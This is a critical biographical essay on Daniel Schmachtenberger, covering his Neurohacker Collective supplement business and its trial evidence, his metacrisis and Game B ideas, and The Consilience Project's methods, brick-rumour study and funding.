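# Daniel Schmachtenberger: A Professional Biography, from Neurohacker Collective to The Consilience Project

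## Who is Daniel Schmachtenberger, and what were his first ventures?

Daniel Schmachtenberger is an American speaker and writer on catastrophic risk, best known for long interviews in which he argues that the world's major crises share causes. He co-founded the supplement company Neurohacker Collective in 2015, wrote the blog Civilization Emerging, took part in the Game B circle, and became a founding member of The Consilience Project, a nonprofit publication. He has since worked increasingly on AI.

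Few firm dates are available for Schmachtenberger's ventures. Before 2015 he ran at least one small think tank. Neurohacker Collective began selling its first supplement, Qualia, in 2016 and raised money from the public in 2017. The notes to Unbeatable Mind's podcast interview *Neurohacking and How It Can It Improve Your Quality of Life* (2016) list him as a founding member of The Consilience Project. The producers revised the interview's web page in February 2021, so the project had probably begun by then.

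In Schmachtenberger's vocabulary, *metacrisis* is the claim that the world's major crises are connected and share underlying causes, which people must address together. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of a civilisation, and *existential risk* is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent collapse. *Sensemaking* is how people, alone and together, work out what is true and what matters before they decide. *Exponential technology* is technology whose power grows at a compounding rate, such as computing, AI and synthetic biology. On Unbeatable Mind he gave the example of computing, where better computers give people the knowledge to build better computers still. He concluded that people have less and less time to adapt, while habits that served them well go out of date faster. The same tools can repair damage or cause it, and he considered nuclear weapons the first technology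 with which humans could destroy themselves.

Nearly all the evidence about his early career comes from him or from organisations he worked with. Two podcasts, The Bledsoe Show and Wellness Force Radio (2017), printed the same biography almost word for word, including the claim that he "is broadening the definition of scientific rigor itself". They almost certainly copied a text that he or Neurohacker Collective supplied, so their agreement is weak evidence. Several of the interviews were also sales pitches. Unbeatable Mind offered listeners 15% off a Qualia subscription, and its host, the former Navy SEAL Mark Divine, said on air that the company's website listed him as a member of the collective.

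### Schooling

According to the supplied biography, he spent his early childhood in Fairfield, Iowa, in a community that practises Transcendental Meditation, which Maharishi Mahesh Yogi popularised. He studied at home, reading Buckminster Fuller (a designer who wanted to plan for the whole planet), Fritjof Capra (a physicist who popularised systems thinking), David Bohm (a theoretical physicist who saw reality as an undivided whole) and others.

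He described this education to Divine as an experiment. His parents set no curriculum, exposed him to as many topics as possible and helped him pursue whatever interested him. He never learned the state capitals, but he studied physics, chemistry and biology as parts of one subject.

Activism was the other large part of his upbringing, and one campaign he described working on is important to understanding his later work. The campaign, against elephant poaching, won fences around a preserve and longer sentences for poachers. Poaching there fell, but the people who lived by it were as poor as before, and the same groups moved on to white rhinos and mountain gorillas. He came to believe that most charitable and government work only displaces problems while the underlying causes get worse. He gave no place, date or organisation, so the story is hard to check.

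He later returned to Fairfield to study at Maharishi University. He told Divine that he studied mathematics and physics there, while the supplied biography lists mathematics and eastern philosophy. He also said that he did a doctorate in psychology "except dissertation", at an institution he did not name. None of these sources mentions a completed degree. He stressed the influence of systems theory, cybernetics and the Santa Fe Institute's complexity research, which all study systems with too many interacting variables for a scientist to isolate one and hold the others constant.

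### The think tanks

Sources give three names for his work before and around the founding of the company. Little is recorded about Strategic Global Solutions beyond its name. RiseUP's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, an undated profile, describes it as the think tank that led to The Emergence Project, but lists no dates, colleagues or publications.

The Emergence Project is slightly less obscure. It came before Neurohacker Collective, since Schmachtenberger told Divine that he and his colleagues started the company "kind of out of the emergence project". Divine called it a think tank that took a systems view of unsolved problems. According to RiseUP, Schmachtenberger wanted in this period to create a continually updated planning system for humanity that would use forecasting and data science to allocate the world's resources. He also wanted new forms of economics and government that would reward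 people for behaviour that enhances life. According to the same profile, he spent much of a decade on an inventory of global resources and solutions and on detailed comparisons of economic systems. Such work ought to have produced documents, but no report or dataset from it seems to be public. The supplied biography mentions "a host of luminaries" who worked with him but names none of them.

Wellness Force Radio and The Biohacking Secrets Show also mention a third organization, Critical Path Institute. Crowdability's *Neurohacker Collective*, a summary of the company's fundraising, describes it as a global strategy think tank and names Schmachtenberger as its founder and director. The institute's start date and output are unknown. RiseUP uses the phrase "critical path" for the planning system he had in mind, so the institute may have been the same project under a new name. That is a guess,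 though, and both podcasts list the institute separately from The Emergence Project.

### Neurohacker Collective

The evidence is better for the company, because it sold a product and had to file papers with a regulator. Expo West's *Qualia Life Sciences*, a trade-show profile, dates the company's founding to 2015. Daniel Schmachtenberger founded it with James Schmachtenberger, and The Longevity & Biohacking Show's *The Neurohacker Collective with Daniel Schmachtenberger* gives Daniel's title as director of research and development.

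The founders gave more than one account of why they started the company. In videos that Neurohacker Collective filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its 2017 crowdfunding, James recalls that at about 18 he bought the alternative-medicine school he had attended and wore himself out running it. He says a three-day intravenous treatment at a clinic in Mexico restored his thinking and made him more empathetic. He concluded that biochemistry could make people both able and willing to work on the world's hard problems. Daniel told The Biohacking Secrets Show that chronic fatigue and brain fog had once left him barely two productive hours a day. He described the company to Divine as the part of a larger plan that dealt with individual physiology.

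Big Think's *Jordan Greenhall* lists Jordan Hall, who then used the surname Greenhall, as Neurohacker's co-founder and chief executive. He had earlier co-founded the digital-video company DivX, and he updates investors on Neurohacker's progress in the crowdfunding videos. According to The Org's *Jordan Greenhall*, he tried an early version of the supplement for a week and then joined Daniel and James, which suggests that the two had begun without him. Crowdability lists James as president. James had become chief executive by the time New Hope Network published *The brand that's finally making nootropics go mainstream*, and Livelong's *James Schmachtenberger* gives him the same title at Qualia Life, the company's present name. The date he took over from Hall is unclear.

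Sales grew quickly. An unnamed speaker in the 2017 filing claims more than 20,000 customers and over $2 million in revenue, with more than $1 million of it from the latest quarter. Crowdability lists $1.8 million in earlier funding, dated September 2016, and a public offer to raise another $1.07 million, with a minimum investment of $500.

### Qualia and the reasoning behind it

Qualia was a nootropic, a supplement sold to improve thinking. Schmachtenberger defined the term more strictly, as something that raises a mental function above a person's normal baseline without harmful side effects. He contrasted nootropics with "smart drugs" such as Adderall, a prescription medicine that some healthy people take to concentrate. According to a reviewer whose video the company included in its filing, Qualia had 42 ingredients in two daily portions, one taken on an empty stomach and one with a meal,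 and cost about $6 a serving. The reviewer complained that a product meant to do everything may do nothing, but liked Qualia on balance, despite a headache and stomach ache on the first day.

Schmachtenberger argued for finding the shortages that held the brain back, correcting many of them together, and leaving the regulating to the body. Concentration depends partly on chemical messengers in the brain, such as acetylcholine and glutamate, whose supply the body constantly adjusts. A drug that pushes up one messenger overrides that control, and the body may respond by turning its own system down, which makes the user dependent. He compared his approach to bodybuilding, in which extra protein does little for people who never train but helps those who train hard enough for nutrition to become the bottleneck. By the same reasoning, he expected Qualia to have only a limited effect on people who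 did not also exercise their minds.

In a second video in the filing, he describes this as a general approach to health. He argues that the body is a complex system in which the brain and the gut, for example, affect each other, so a search for one molecule that acts on one pathway will miss most of what matters. The aim, he says, should be to help the body regulate itself better, and to have that improvement last after the person stops taking the product. He also wanted to combine supplements with other methods, such as brain stimulation, and to tailor the mixture to the individual. He told Divine that the company was working on an AI system that would recommend products based on a customer's data.

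### The evidence for the products

If the ingredients interact as Schmachtenberger argued, studies of single ingredients can't show whether the mixture works. That requires testing the whole formula against a placebo. He said in November 2016 that the company was already running clinical trials, but no controlled trial of the original Qualia appears to have been made public. The known trials tested later products, and the company sponsored or funded them.

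Neurohacker Collective (2018) announced its first result, from a pilot study of Qualia Mind, a later nootropic, in 23 customers who had chosen to take free cognitive tests with their purchase. They took the tests before starting the supplement, after the first dose and after five days, and the company reported better reasoning, verbal ability and concentration. The evidence was weak because the study had no placebo group, so it could not separate the supplement's effect from that of expectation, or from the improvement most people show when they repeat a test.

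A much better trial followed. Its registration, in MedPath's *Safety and Efficacy Study of Qualia Mind on Cognition in a Healthy Population*, describes a randomised, double-blind, crossover study in which 60 healthy adults would take both Qualia Mind and a placebo, half in each order. A site in Chicago ran it, and the main outcomes were changes in overall mental performance, verbal ability and reasoning after five days. The study is complete, but the registry entry contains no results. Marcus (2026), in *Neurohacker Collective Review 2026*, reports that four measures improved slightly more on Qualia Mind than on placebo, but the differences were not statistically significant. He reviews supplements on a site that links to shops selling rival products, so his account calls for some caution. He also writes that five days is too short for some ingredients, such as the herb rhodiola, which needs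 four to six weeks. If his report is right, the trial is evidence against the quick gains that the pilot had advertised, but it did not test for slower ones. It also could not test the boldest claim, which Waterlow repeats in *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, an admiring write-up of an interview, that the benefit lasts even after the customer stops taking the product.

The company has a clearer result for Qualia NAD+, which it sells for healthy ageing. Cells need the molecule NAD+ to produce energy, and its level falls with age. Marcus cites a company-funded, placebo-controlled study in which blood levels of NAD+ rose 74% on the supplement and 4% on placebo. That analysis covered only 25 people, nine of whom took the supplement, whereas ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of Qualia NAD+ Supplementation on NAD Levels* gives an enrolment of 92 for the same trial. Nutraceuticals World's *Qualia NAD+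 Supplement Boosts NAD+ Levels* describes an unpublished four-week study of 63 adults. A higher blood level does not necessarily mean better health, and it has no direct bearing on whether Qualia sharpened anyone's thinking.

It is unclear how much Schmachtenberger contributed to this later research, because the date he stopped working at the company day to day is unknown. *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, a profile in the investor database Zonebourse, lists him as director of research and development from 2015 with no end date, but the entry may be outdated. The Unbeatable Mind notes still describe him as a member of the collective alongside his role at The Consilience Project. Helena's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, another profile that mentions The Consilience Project, omits the company. He most likely drifted away as the newer project took up his time. The company changed its name to Qualia Life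 Sciences in September 2024, according to Marcus.

### From the body to society

The ideas he used to sell a supplement closely resemble those he later applied to civilisation. In the interview with Waterlow, he argued that a chronic disease often has no single cause. Toxins, infections, stress and lack of movement each slightly weaken the body's ability to regulate itself and make it more vulnerable to the next problem, until the damage is bad enough for doctors to name. He said medicine is mostly set up to treat acute illness and handles chronic illness badly. His account of the metacrisis applies the same diagnosis on a larger scale, with many interacting failures and institutions that treat them one at a time. He drew a similar connection with technology, telling Waterlow that humans had changed their surroundings faster than their genes could adapt.

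His distrust of outside control also extended to government. When Divine asked him in 2016 whether governments could simply ban overfishing and deforestation, he said it wouldn't work, because even an enlightened law becomes authoritarian when a state imposes it by force on people who don't understand it. He wanted societies to govern themselves from the bottom up, much as he wanted Qualia to support the body's own regulation rather than override it.

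Schmachtenberger says that the poaching campaign and The Emergence Project came before his health company, and that he started the company to act on conclusions he had already reached about society. His ideas about health and society developed together, and both drew on systems theory.

The comparison between bodies and societies also has a limit, because a company can grow rich for decades on damage that other people suffer. Schmachtenberger told Divine that a liver cannot gain by harming a kidney, since both die with the body, and that people depend on the biosphere in the same way. He proposed an economy in which nobody could profit by pushing harm onto others, and said tools such as sensor networks that keep a running inventory of the world's resources might help build one. He did not explain why those who profit under the present rules would agree to change them.

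## What did he argue at Civilization Emerging, and what was his part in Game B?

Schmachtenberger collected his thinking about society on Civilization Emerging, his personal site and blog. Its start date is unclear. The writer Charles Eisenstein (2019) links to it from the page for a March 2019 interview, but that page also calls Schmachtenberger a founding member of The Consilience Project, so someone may have edited the page later. The biography on Civilization Emerging's *A Republic, If You Can Keep It with Daniel Schmachtenberger* says his central interest is "comprehensive civilization (re)design", by which he means improving how people form shared values, make sense of the world and choose together.

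The site was largely a library of interviews. It has pages for Homegrown Humans' *Existential Risk* and for Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking*, a conversation about why public information had become unreliable. Rebel Wisdom, a British interview channel, released five videos under that title in 2019 and 2020. Schmachtenberger is the speaker in four, including *The War on Sensemaking IV* (2020), on the pandemic and conspiracy theories. He also appeared on Future Thinkers, on Eisenstein's podcast and in Emerge's *Utopia or Bust*. The Great Simplification (2022), a podcast on energy and the economy, released the fourth instalment of a series with him in October 2022.

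According to his standard biography, he spoke publicly to popularise these subjects and draw more people into working on them. No book or paper from this period seems to set out the whole argument, so readers have to assemble it from many hours of talk, in which his terms sometimes shift.

### How Game B began

The Game B circle uses "Game A" for the present competitive order and "Game B" for the cooperative order they want in its place. The idea grew out of conversations between Jordan Hall, later Schmachtenberger's business partner, and Jim Rutt, a former chief executive of the domain-name company Network Solutions. Both were trustees of the Santa Fe Institute. In Denizen's undated podcast *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt says their first long talk was in about 2008.

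In 2012 Rutt wrote a roughly 65-page paper and sent it first to Hall. America2.news' *Part Six*, which draws on a September 2025 interview with Rutt, describes the paper as a design for a new US monetary system. Hall brought in the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein. In September 2012, by Rutt's account, the group decided to meet in person, and eight or nine people flew to Staunton, Virginia.

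They decided to start a political party. Rutt recalls launching the Emancipation Party in late 2012 with 25 or 30 core members. Its platform included a basic income, a new financial system and an end to the war on drugs. America2.news dates the party and all five Staunton meetings to 2013. The two accounts differ only slightly, since Rutt told Denizen that the meetings were held about every six weeks over roughly nine months, which would run from late 2012 into the middle of 2013.

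The party never took off. According to America2.news, younger people suspected a scam because the party charged dues. Rutt says the members also came to doubt that ten reforms could fix what was wrong. Hall had first drawn Game B on a whiteboard as a ramp into the party, and it gradually became the main project.

The group then split between members who wanted to redesign institutions and those who wanted individuals to change first. Rutt called off a sixth meeting, planned for August 2013, and in January 2014 he announced "spore mode," in which members would disperse with what they had learned. The name refers to fungal spores, which can lie dormant for years until conditions improve.

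Weinstein revived interest in Game B in December 2017 by discussing it on Joe Rogan's podcast. In 2018, people searching for the term found a nearly silent Facebook group that Rutt had set up in 2014 for the old members, and it grew to several thousand people. Rutt put his effort into "Proto-Bs", experimental communities that would trade with one another and compare results. Hall told Denizen that he had essentially no connection with the popular movement. Rutt died on 27 May 2026, as Rowson (2026) notes in *Howdy on the other side*. He was still working on a book about Game B, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*.

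### Schmachtenberger's part

Schmachtenberger does not appear in either account of the Staunton meetings. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2021, he told Rutt that Hall had introduced them and that Hall had belonged to the original Game B crew "with you", without including himself. Rutt's introduction to their first recorded interview, released on 12 August 2019, also suggests that Schmachtenberger was not a co-founder. Rutt presents him as an independent thinker whose work he had followed "for some time" (The Jim Rutt Show, 2019, *Transcript of Episode 7*).

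Hall gives the fullest account. After the break-up he went to San Diego, where he met Schmachtenberger and the philosopher Forrest Landry. They had reached much the same conclusions separately, and the three spent years building a common language. Rutt told Denizen that the theory came out of Staunton and that these three then refined and expanded it. Rutt and Weinstein later called their version the "San Diego interpretation" of Game B. Schmachtenberger was thus a later ally who became one of the movement's main theorists. Rutt and Hall have an interest in being credited as its founders, but Schmachtenberger's own statements agree with theirs.

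He and Hall probably met in 2013 or 2014, between the break-up and the founding of Neurohacker Collective. America2.news is unreliable on this period because it dates The Emergence Project to 2018, although that think tank came before the company.

Hall recalls that Schmachtenberger came "out of the integral universe" and did not yet use the language of complexity. Integral theory is the philosopher Ken Wilber's attempt to fit science, psychology and spirituality into one scheme. By 2016 Schmachtenberger was naming the Santa Fe Institute's research among his influences. He may well have picked some of that up from Hall, although he had read systems thinkers since childhood. In a November episode of The Jim Rutt Show (2019), Hall in turn credited "my friend Daniel" with the language of rivalrous game theory and the idea that Game A is bound to end itself. Rutt gave Schmachtenberger an audience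 through three interviews by 2021 and became an adviser to The Consilience Project.

Accounts differ on where Schmachtenberger stood in the old dispute over whether to focus on institutions or personal growth. America2.news places him closer to personal growth, and his work with Neurohacker Collective, which sold supplements for better thinking, fits that description. *Towards Game B*, an unsigned draft essay that responds to his ideas, praises him for emphasizing the redesign of society over changing mindsets. In the 2021 interview he called for both, because he thought new institutions would have to grow out of a population able to run them. Rutt and Hall had also come to want both.

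### The argument

Schmachtenberger uses the term "generator functions" for the shared causes behind the metacrisis. Globehackers' *the only way we'll have a future*, an outline of one of his Future Thinkers interviews, lists the main one as win-lose games multiplied by exponential technology.

Schmachtenberger's argument starts from rivalrous dynamics, in which one party gains by making another lose. Each side then has to adopt whatever wins. He told Rutt that when one army develops a better weapon, its rival must match it, improve on it and build a defence against it. An army that refuses on principle does not stop the race and may lose the next war. On Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, he said that this kind of selection favours whatever dominates when resources are scarce, whether or not it is true or good.

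Technology then raises the harm each contest can do. The step from catapult to cannon made wars bloodier, but the damage stayed local, and when Rome or the Maya fell the rest of humanity carried on. Nuclear weapons continued the same race but put the whole planet at risk. Schmachtenberger made the same point about fishing, noting that people could always empty a lake of fish but only recently became able to do this to an ocean. Hall added on The Jim Rutt Show that the number of dangerous parties also grows, and he expected gene editing to give large criminal groups powers that only the United States and the Soviet Union once had.

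The third step is that the planet is finite. Schmachtenberger argued on Future Thinkers that a money system built on interest needs the economy to keep growing, and that growth has mostly meant extracting materials, using them once and throwing them away. Population and consumption per person have risen together, so their effects multiply. He calls such a system self-terminating because it destroys what it runs on. He did not regard the growth era as a mistake, and said capitalism had produced the technology for the next stage. He compared humanity to a chick that eats up the contents of its egg and must then hatch. The comparison is too comforting, because a civilisation has no inherited instructions for its next stage as a chick does for hatching.

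Rivalry and growth are separate problems, because two countries with flat economies could still destroy each other and a world at peace could still exhaust its soil. Hall connected them by arguing that anyone who holds back falls behind those who don't, so each party keeps expanding even when it can see the damage.

Schmachtenberger concludes from these steps that people must change the rivalry itself, because trying to repair its results will fail or move the harm elsewhere. He gave Rutt two examples from climate policy. Farmers could use nitrogen fertiliser to grow plants that absorb carbon dioxide, but the runoff would enlarge the dead zones in the sea. If only some countries joined a carbon scheme, those that stayed out could gain power over those that joined, and people who foresaw this would fight the scheme from the start.

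### A fishery with ten boats

In a multipolar trap, each party acts sensibly for itself but helps bring about a result that all of them would rather avoid. Suppose ten boats share a bay that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The stock left at the end of a season grows by a quarter before the next, up to the bay's limit of 100 tonnes. If each boat catches 2 tonnes, 80 tonnes remain and the stock recovers to 100, so the fleet can repeat this catch indefinitely.

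Now one boat takes 4 tonnes, so the fleet leaves 78 tonnes, which grow to 97.5. To restore the stock, the boats must together catch 2.5 tonnes less next season, or 0.25 tonnes each if they share the cut. The boat that overfished has gained 2 tonnes and lost 0.25. Holding back is no more worthwhile for a boat whose nine neighbours are already overfishing, since they will take most of what it leaves.

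So each of the ten boats takes 4 tonnes a season. The stock is 75 tonnes at the start of the second season, about 44 at the start of the third and less than 5 at the start of the fourth. By then each boat has caught 12 tonnes, and the fishery is finished. With restraint, each would have caught the same 12 tonnes by the end of the sixth season, and the bay would still be full. Better equipment empties the bay sooner, by the end of the second season if every boat can land 8 tonnes a season.

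A rule can break the trap without making anyone less selfish. If the harbour fines a boat the value of 3 tonnes of fish for exceeding its quota, catching 2 extra tonnes costs the boat the value of 3.25 tonnes. The harbour only has to catch the boats that exceed their quotas and collect the fines.

### Can rules contain the race?

Governments have made rules of this kind work between countries without first ending capitalism or the rivalry of the great powers. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

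Schmachtenberger accepts that rules can work for a time. In the 2021 interview he credited the order that followed the Second World War with preventing a third world war for about 75 years, though not proxy wars. Nuclear weapons had made war between great powers unwinnable, and trade had made it unprofitable. But he argued that this peace also depended on growth, which let countries have more without taking it from their neighbours, and growth was now reaching the planet's limits. The supply chains that connected countries could also spread one country's failure to all of them, as people began to see during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rutt called deterrence an ad hoc brake and pointed out that the weapons still exist.

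This is a serious answer about war between great powers, where no authority exists to penalise those who break an agreement. It is a much weaker argument that every trap has to wait for a new civilisation. The ozone treaty dealt with one trap by itself, and whether a fix moves the harm elsewhere has to be checked case by case. He says the poachers in his early campaign moved on to other animals, but a fishing quota in one bay may or may not send the boats to the next.

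The idea of a generator function is harder to test, because rivalry can explain almost anything after the event. The Soviet Union, a planned economy without competing private firms, drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, but even that could be attributed to competition with the West. The term also has more than one meaning. *Towards Game B* uses it for the requirements that a new civilisation must meet, while Schmachtenberger usually uses it for a cause of the present dangers.

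A more testable version of the claim would be that harm returns in another form whenever a reform leaves the underlying incentive unchanged. Researchers could test this by comparing past treaties and regulations, but in these interviews Schmachtenberger argues from single examples.

Outside critics have mostly complained of vagueness. In Decoding the Gurus' *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking*, the podcasters Chris Kavanagh and Matthew Browne mock a conversation between Schmachtenberger, Hall and the writer Jamie Wheal, comparing defining sensemaking to "trying to staple a jellyfish to a wall". That is a fair complaint about how the three talk, but it doesn't address the argument about arms races and fisheries. *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, asks why that community had largely ignored his work. One commenter,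 who describes their own view as uninformed, calls the concept "pretty sus".

### What would replace Game A?

In *What's a Meta For?*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2022) objects that Game B has no real theory of change. He quotes Hall saying that Game B cannot be defined in any finite set of statements and that talking about it is "a fundamental error". Rushkoff prefers gradual reform, with attention to who gets hurt along the way, and thinks visions of a wholly new order distract from people at risk now.

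Rushkoff does not name Schmachtenberger, whose proposals are more specific than Hall's. On Future Thinkers, Schmachtenberger set three conditions for the physical economy: it should turn all its waste into new goods, work without growth, and keep improving what it makes from the same materials, with energy as the only constant input. Automation would do the unpleasant jobs, so neither the state nor the threat of homelessness would have to force people into them. Basic income would be a first step, and the main measure of wealth would be what everyone shares. He also rejected a perfected final system in favor of a "protopian" process of continual improvement, which is a reasonable reply to anyone who demands a complete blueprint.

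These mostly describe the society he wants. He says little about who would enforce the conditions, or what would happen to the first country that gave up growth while its rivals kept arming. He answers the objection that people with a guaranteed income might do nothing by saying that schooling has broken the curiosity they had as children. That may be true of some, but he cites no trial of basic income.

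*Towards Game B*, a friendly critique, accepts Schmachtenberger's diagnosis but argues that existing practices already meet his requirements, so people should study those before inventing a civilisation from nothing. The draft separates goals that people want to finish quickly, such as filing taxes, from practices they value for their own sake, such as playing music. Markets, contracts and courts serve the goals very well, but the draft argues that society has done far less to support the practices. This gives reformers a place to start but does little to address the problem of weapons.

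The founders disagree about when Game A began, and so about how much has to be replaced. Rutt told Schmachtenberger that it conveniently began in 1694, with the Bank of England. In Life Itself's *From Dotcom Boom to Game A Collapse*, Rutt and his host trace it to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia. Hall puts its origin thousands of years earlier, with farming. If the problems started with a central bank, a new monetary system might fix many of them, but Hall's date would call into question nearly everything since the Stone Age. A reader who wrote in after Rutt's death remembered guests at a roast of him asking what Game B even was.

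Rutt's practical answer was to build up from communities of about 150 people, perhaps as many as 1,500. Hall told Denizen that people in a small group deal with one another repeatedly and remember who cheated, so cheating no longer benefits the cheater. Ten boats from one village might manage their bay without any fine. The trap returns between villages, where Rutt hoped that shared protocols for trade and migration would replace personal trust.

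Game B would also have to survive alongside Game A. Hall and Rutt expected it to win because its members would think and work together better, so a society founded on ending rivalry would first have to beat its rivals. The Staunton group is an awkward precedent because it fell apart within about a year, although nearly all of its perhaps one hundred members wanted the same thing. Rutt later said that they had never discussed governance.

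## What was The Consilience Project, and what became of it?

The Consilience Project, a free online publication, was Schmachtenberger's attempt to help create a population able to run the new institutions he wanted. The team had published a slide deck about it by August 2020, according to Sloww's reader's guide, *The Consilience Project 101*. An early version of the site went up around April 2021, and on 17 May the blog Conversational Leadership reported that the site was open.

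Schmachtenberger explained the project's purpose on The Jim Rutt Show that April. He argued that under a king or a politburo only the rulers need to understand the decisions, but citizens of a republic take part in them, so they need schooling that prepares them to judge public questions and a press that keeps them informed. He said that both had decayed in the United States while the questions grew harder, and that a public unable to follow what its government does is not really governing itself.

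The project called what was failing the *epistemic commons*, meaning the shared processes, such as journalism, education and public debate, through which a society forms its beliefs. The project's glossary describes it as a public resource that everyone can use and everyone helps to shape. Schmachtenberger preferred the term to "knowledge commons" because it covers how people come to agree that something is true, as well as the facts they agree on.

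He put much of the blame on advertising. A social media company earns more the longer people stay on its site, so its software learns what keeps each user there, and fear and outrage hold people better than careful argument. This can polarise a country without anyone at Facebook intending it. Political camps then copy and improve on each other's propaganda, much as armies do with weapons. He feared that a country whose citizens spend their energy fighting each other would lose ground to autocracies that impose unity.

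He also appealed, carelessly, to the American founders. He paraphrased George Washington as saying that the federal government's first aim should be to educate every citizen in the science of government, and concluded that Washington had ranked education above law and defence. In the passage, from his 1796 message to Congress, Washington was describing the purpose of a national university he wanted to create. It shows that he valued civic education, but he did not rank it above law or defence.

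### Who ran it

Schmachtenberger's standard biography calls him a founding member of the project, while Conversational Leadership calls him a co-founder. Both are accurate, but "founding member" understates his role. He was president and chief executive of the parent organisation, the Civilization Research Institute (CRI), and Rutt referred to the publication as his.

The Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists Schmachtenberger under project strategy. Zak Stein, an education researcher and philosopher, worked on strategy and editing. Alex Randall, formerly of the UK government, worked on editing and policy. Samo Burja, founder of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, contributed geopolitical research, and his colleague Ben Landau-Taylor contributed economic research. Jess Webb, a former US military intelligence analyst, studied social networks, and Julia Pope, a former radio journalist,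 handled partnerships.

Rutt had advised the project almost since it began. He disclosed this in his interviews with Schmachtenberger and Burja. In the Burja interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 034*, he also warned listeners that he might be gentler than usual. The two interviews are the fullest accounts of how the project was meant to work, but Rutt challenges little in either.

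Burja told Rutt that one or two researchers usually led each article. Colleagues then argued over whether it was right, and an editor made it clearer, so a piece might take a month. The team interviewed sources and looked into their interests. For example, before relying on a report about what a North Korean attack might do to the American power grid, Burja would want to know whether the group behind it only produced reports in favour of war with North Korea.

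### Three kinds of article

The *foundation series* set out the theory. One of its first pieces, *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons*, made the argument about self-government, and a companion piece explained why making sense of public issues is harder now than in 1776. Schmachtenberger chose linked articles over a book so that readers could start with whatever interested them.

*Situational assessments* were meant to apply the theory to current events. Early subjects included China's building projects in East Africa and the difference between French and American secularism. An assessment of Taiwan, to which Burja contributed, described how a conflict with mainland hackers in 1999 led the island to set up a security task force and bring technically skilled people into government. Schmachtenberger admitted that the team wrote the first assessments before finishing the theory, so it could not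 apply much of the theory in them. He regarded them as prototypes, published to show that the team could do more than theorise.

*Meta-news* covered subjects on which people had already taken sides, such as climate change or the origin of COVID-19. Schmachtenberger thought readers would see another balanced article on such a subject as just another opinion. Meta-news articles would instead trace how each competing account arose, who had an interest in it, and where its supporters had cherry-picked facts or taken them out of context. He hoped readers would then recognise these techniques elsewhere, including on their own side.

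### Who planted the bricks?

The first meta-news study looked at a rumour from the protests after police killed George Floyd in May 2020. Videos showed piles of bricks near protest sites, and people accused one another of planting them to start riots. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that the team had picked an easy case, a story that lasted only a few weeks, because the method takes so much labour.

He also said that they had processed every article on the subject, a couple of thousand. But according to The Consilience Project's published study, the team sifted more than a thousand stories and analysed just under 70. Its search of Media Cloud, a public database of news coverage, returned 592 stories for 30 May and 674 for 1 June, so he may have been thinking of the total number of search results.

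The team charted coverage over time using the search results, and used the network-analysis program Gephi to show which outlets' stories people shared most on Facebook. For the closer analysis, they chose stories they considered representative from across the political spectrum and compared their themes, arguments and evidence.

The most useful part of the study traces how people came to use the same kind of video to support opposite accusations. On 30 May Reuben Lael, who had joined a protest in Dallas, tweeted a video of bricks outside a courthouse and called them a set-up. He seems to have suspected the authorities of trying to discredit the protesters. The next day the right-wing site Breitbart ran a story on his tweet that included a reply blaming Antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists. Within days the White House was circulating a compilation of brick videos as proof that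 Antifa was staging weapons.

Reporters then checked the locations. NBC News traced the Dallas bricks to a parking lot near a construction site, where they already appeared in a street-level image from February. The Intercept (2020) reported that almost all of the White House's video showed ordinary building materials from projects that had begun before the protests. Snopes' *Were Pallets of Bricks Strategically Placed at US Protest Sites?* confirmed that there were bricks along protest routes but found that in several cities they had been placed for construction long before Floyd's death.

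The Consilience Project argued that the coverage had treated two separate claims as one: that *agents provocateurs*, people who join a protest in order to turn it violent, had been active, and that they had planted the bricks. Some outlets disproved the story about the bricks and wrote as if they had disproved the one about provocateurs too, while others took any pile of bricks as proof of a plot. It also criticised an Associated Press analysis of 217 arrests in Minneapolis and Washington, which found that more than 85% of those arrested were local. Few of the arrests were for serious violence, so they could not show who had caused it.

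The study's conclusion is less careful. It borrows the verdict "Not Proven" from Scottish law and leaves open whether provocateurs were at work. That verdict suits the claim about provocateurs, since protesters and police who saw a stranger smash a window could not tell who, if anyone, had sent him. It is too weak for the claims about the bricks, because the study accepts that reporters had shown most of the specific ones to be wrong. Rutt concluded from it that nobody who takes knowledge seriously should hold a firm view on the subject. If an adviser to the project could draw that lesson, other readers probably did too, and were left less certain than the evidence allowed.

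The share counts measure interest in the protests more than interest in planted bricks. The most widely shared story in the sample, from the conservative site The Federalist, had more than 133,000 Facebook shares, but judging by its headline, it was about whether the riots were peaceful and whether police had used tear gas. The study concludes that rapid fact-checking made public understanding worse, but showing that would take evidence of what readers believed before and after the fact-checking, which articles and share counts don't provide.

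### The rules and the objections to them

The project carried no advertising, charged readers nothing and promised never to sell their data. These policies followed from Schmachtenberger's view that advertising had corrupted the media. They also left the project entirely dependent on donors. Rutt acknowledged that fundraising would be a heavy burden, but the team said it would rather do less than compromise.

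To stop donors from taking the place of advertisers, the project refused any gift with conditions attached and promised to investigate anyone who proposed conditions. But a donor who supplies much of the budget doesn't need to state a condition, because the staff know what they stand to lose. *Civilization Research Initiative*, a page in the charity database Granted, lists two grants of $1 million each to CRI in 2022 from the NoVo Foundation, the philanthropy of Peter and Jennifer Buffett. CRI received about $2.26 million in contributions that year, so NoVo may have supplied 88% of them, or 44% if the database counted one grant twice. Burja had told Rutt that organisations like this should avoid relying on one donor. None of this implies that NoVo influenced an article. These grants are public only because American private foundations must disclose the ones they make, whereas a rich individual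 could have given the same sum without being publicly named.

The project's articles had no bylines. Rutt proposed this rule, arguing that writers with bylines promote themselves and so write more provocatively. The project also said that without bylines, readers would judge the content instead of the author, writers could follow the evidence without fear for their careers, and staff would work as hard on a colleague's article as on their own.

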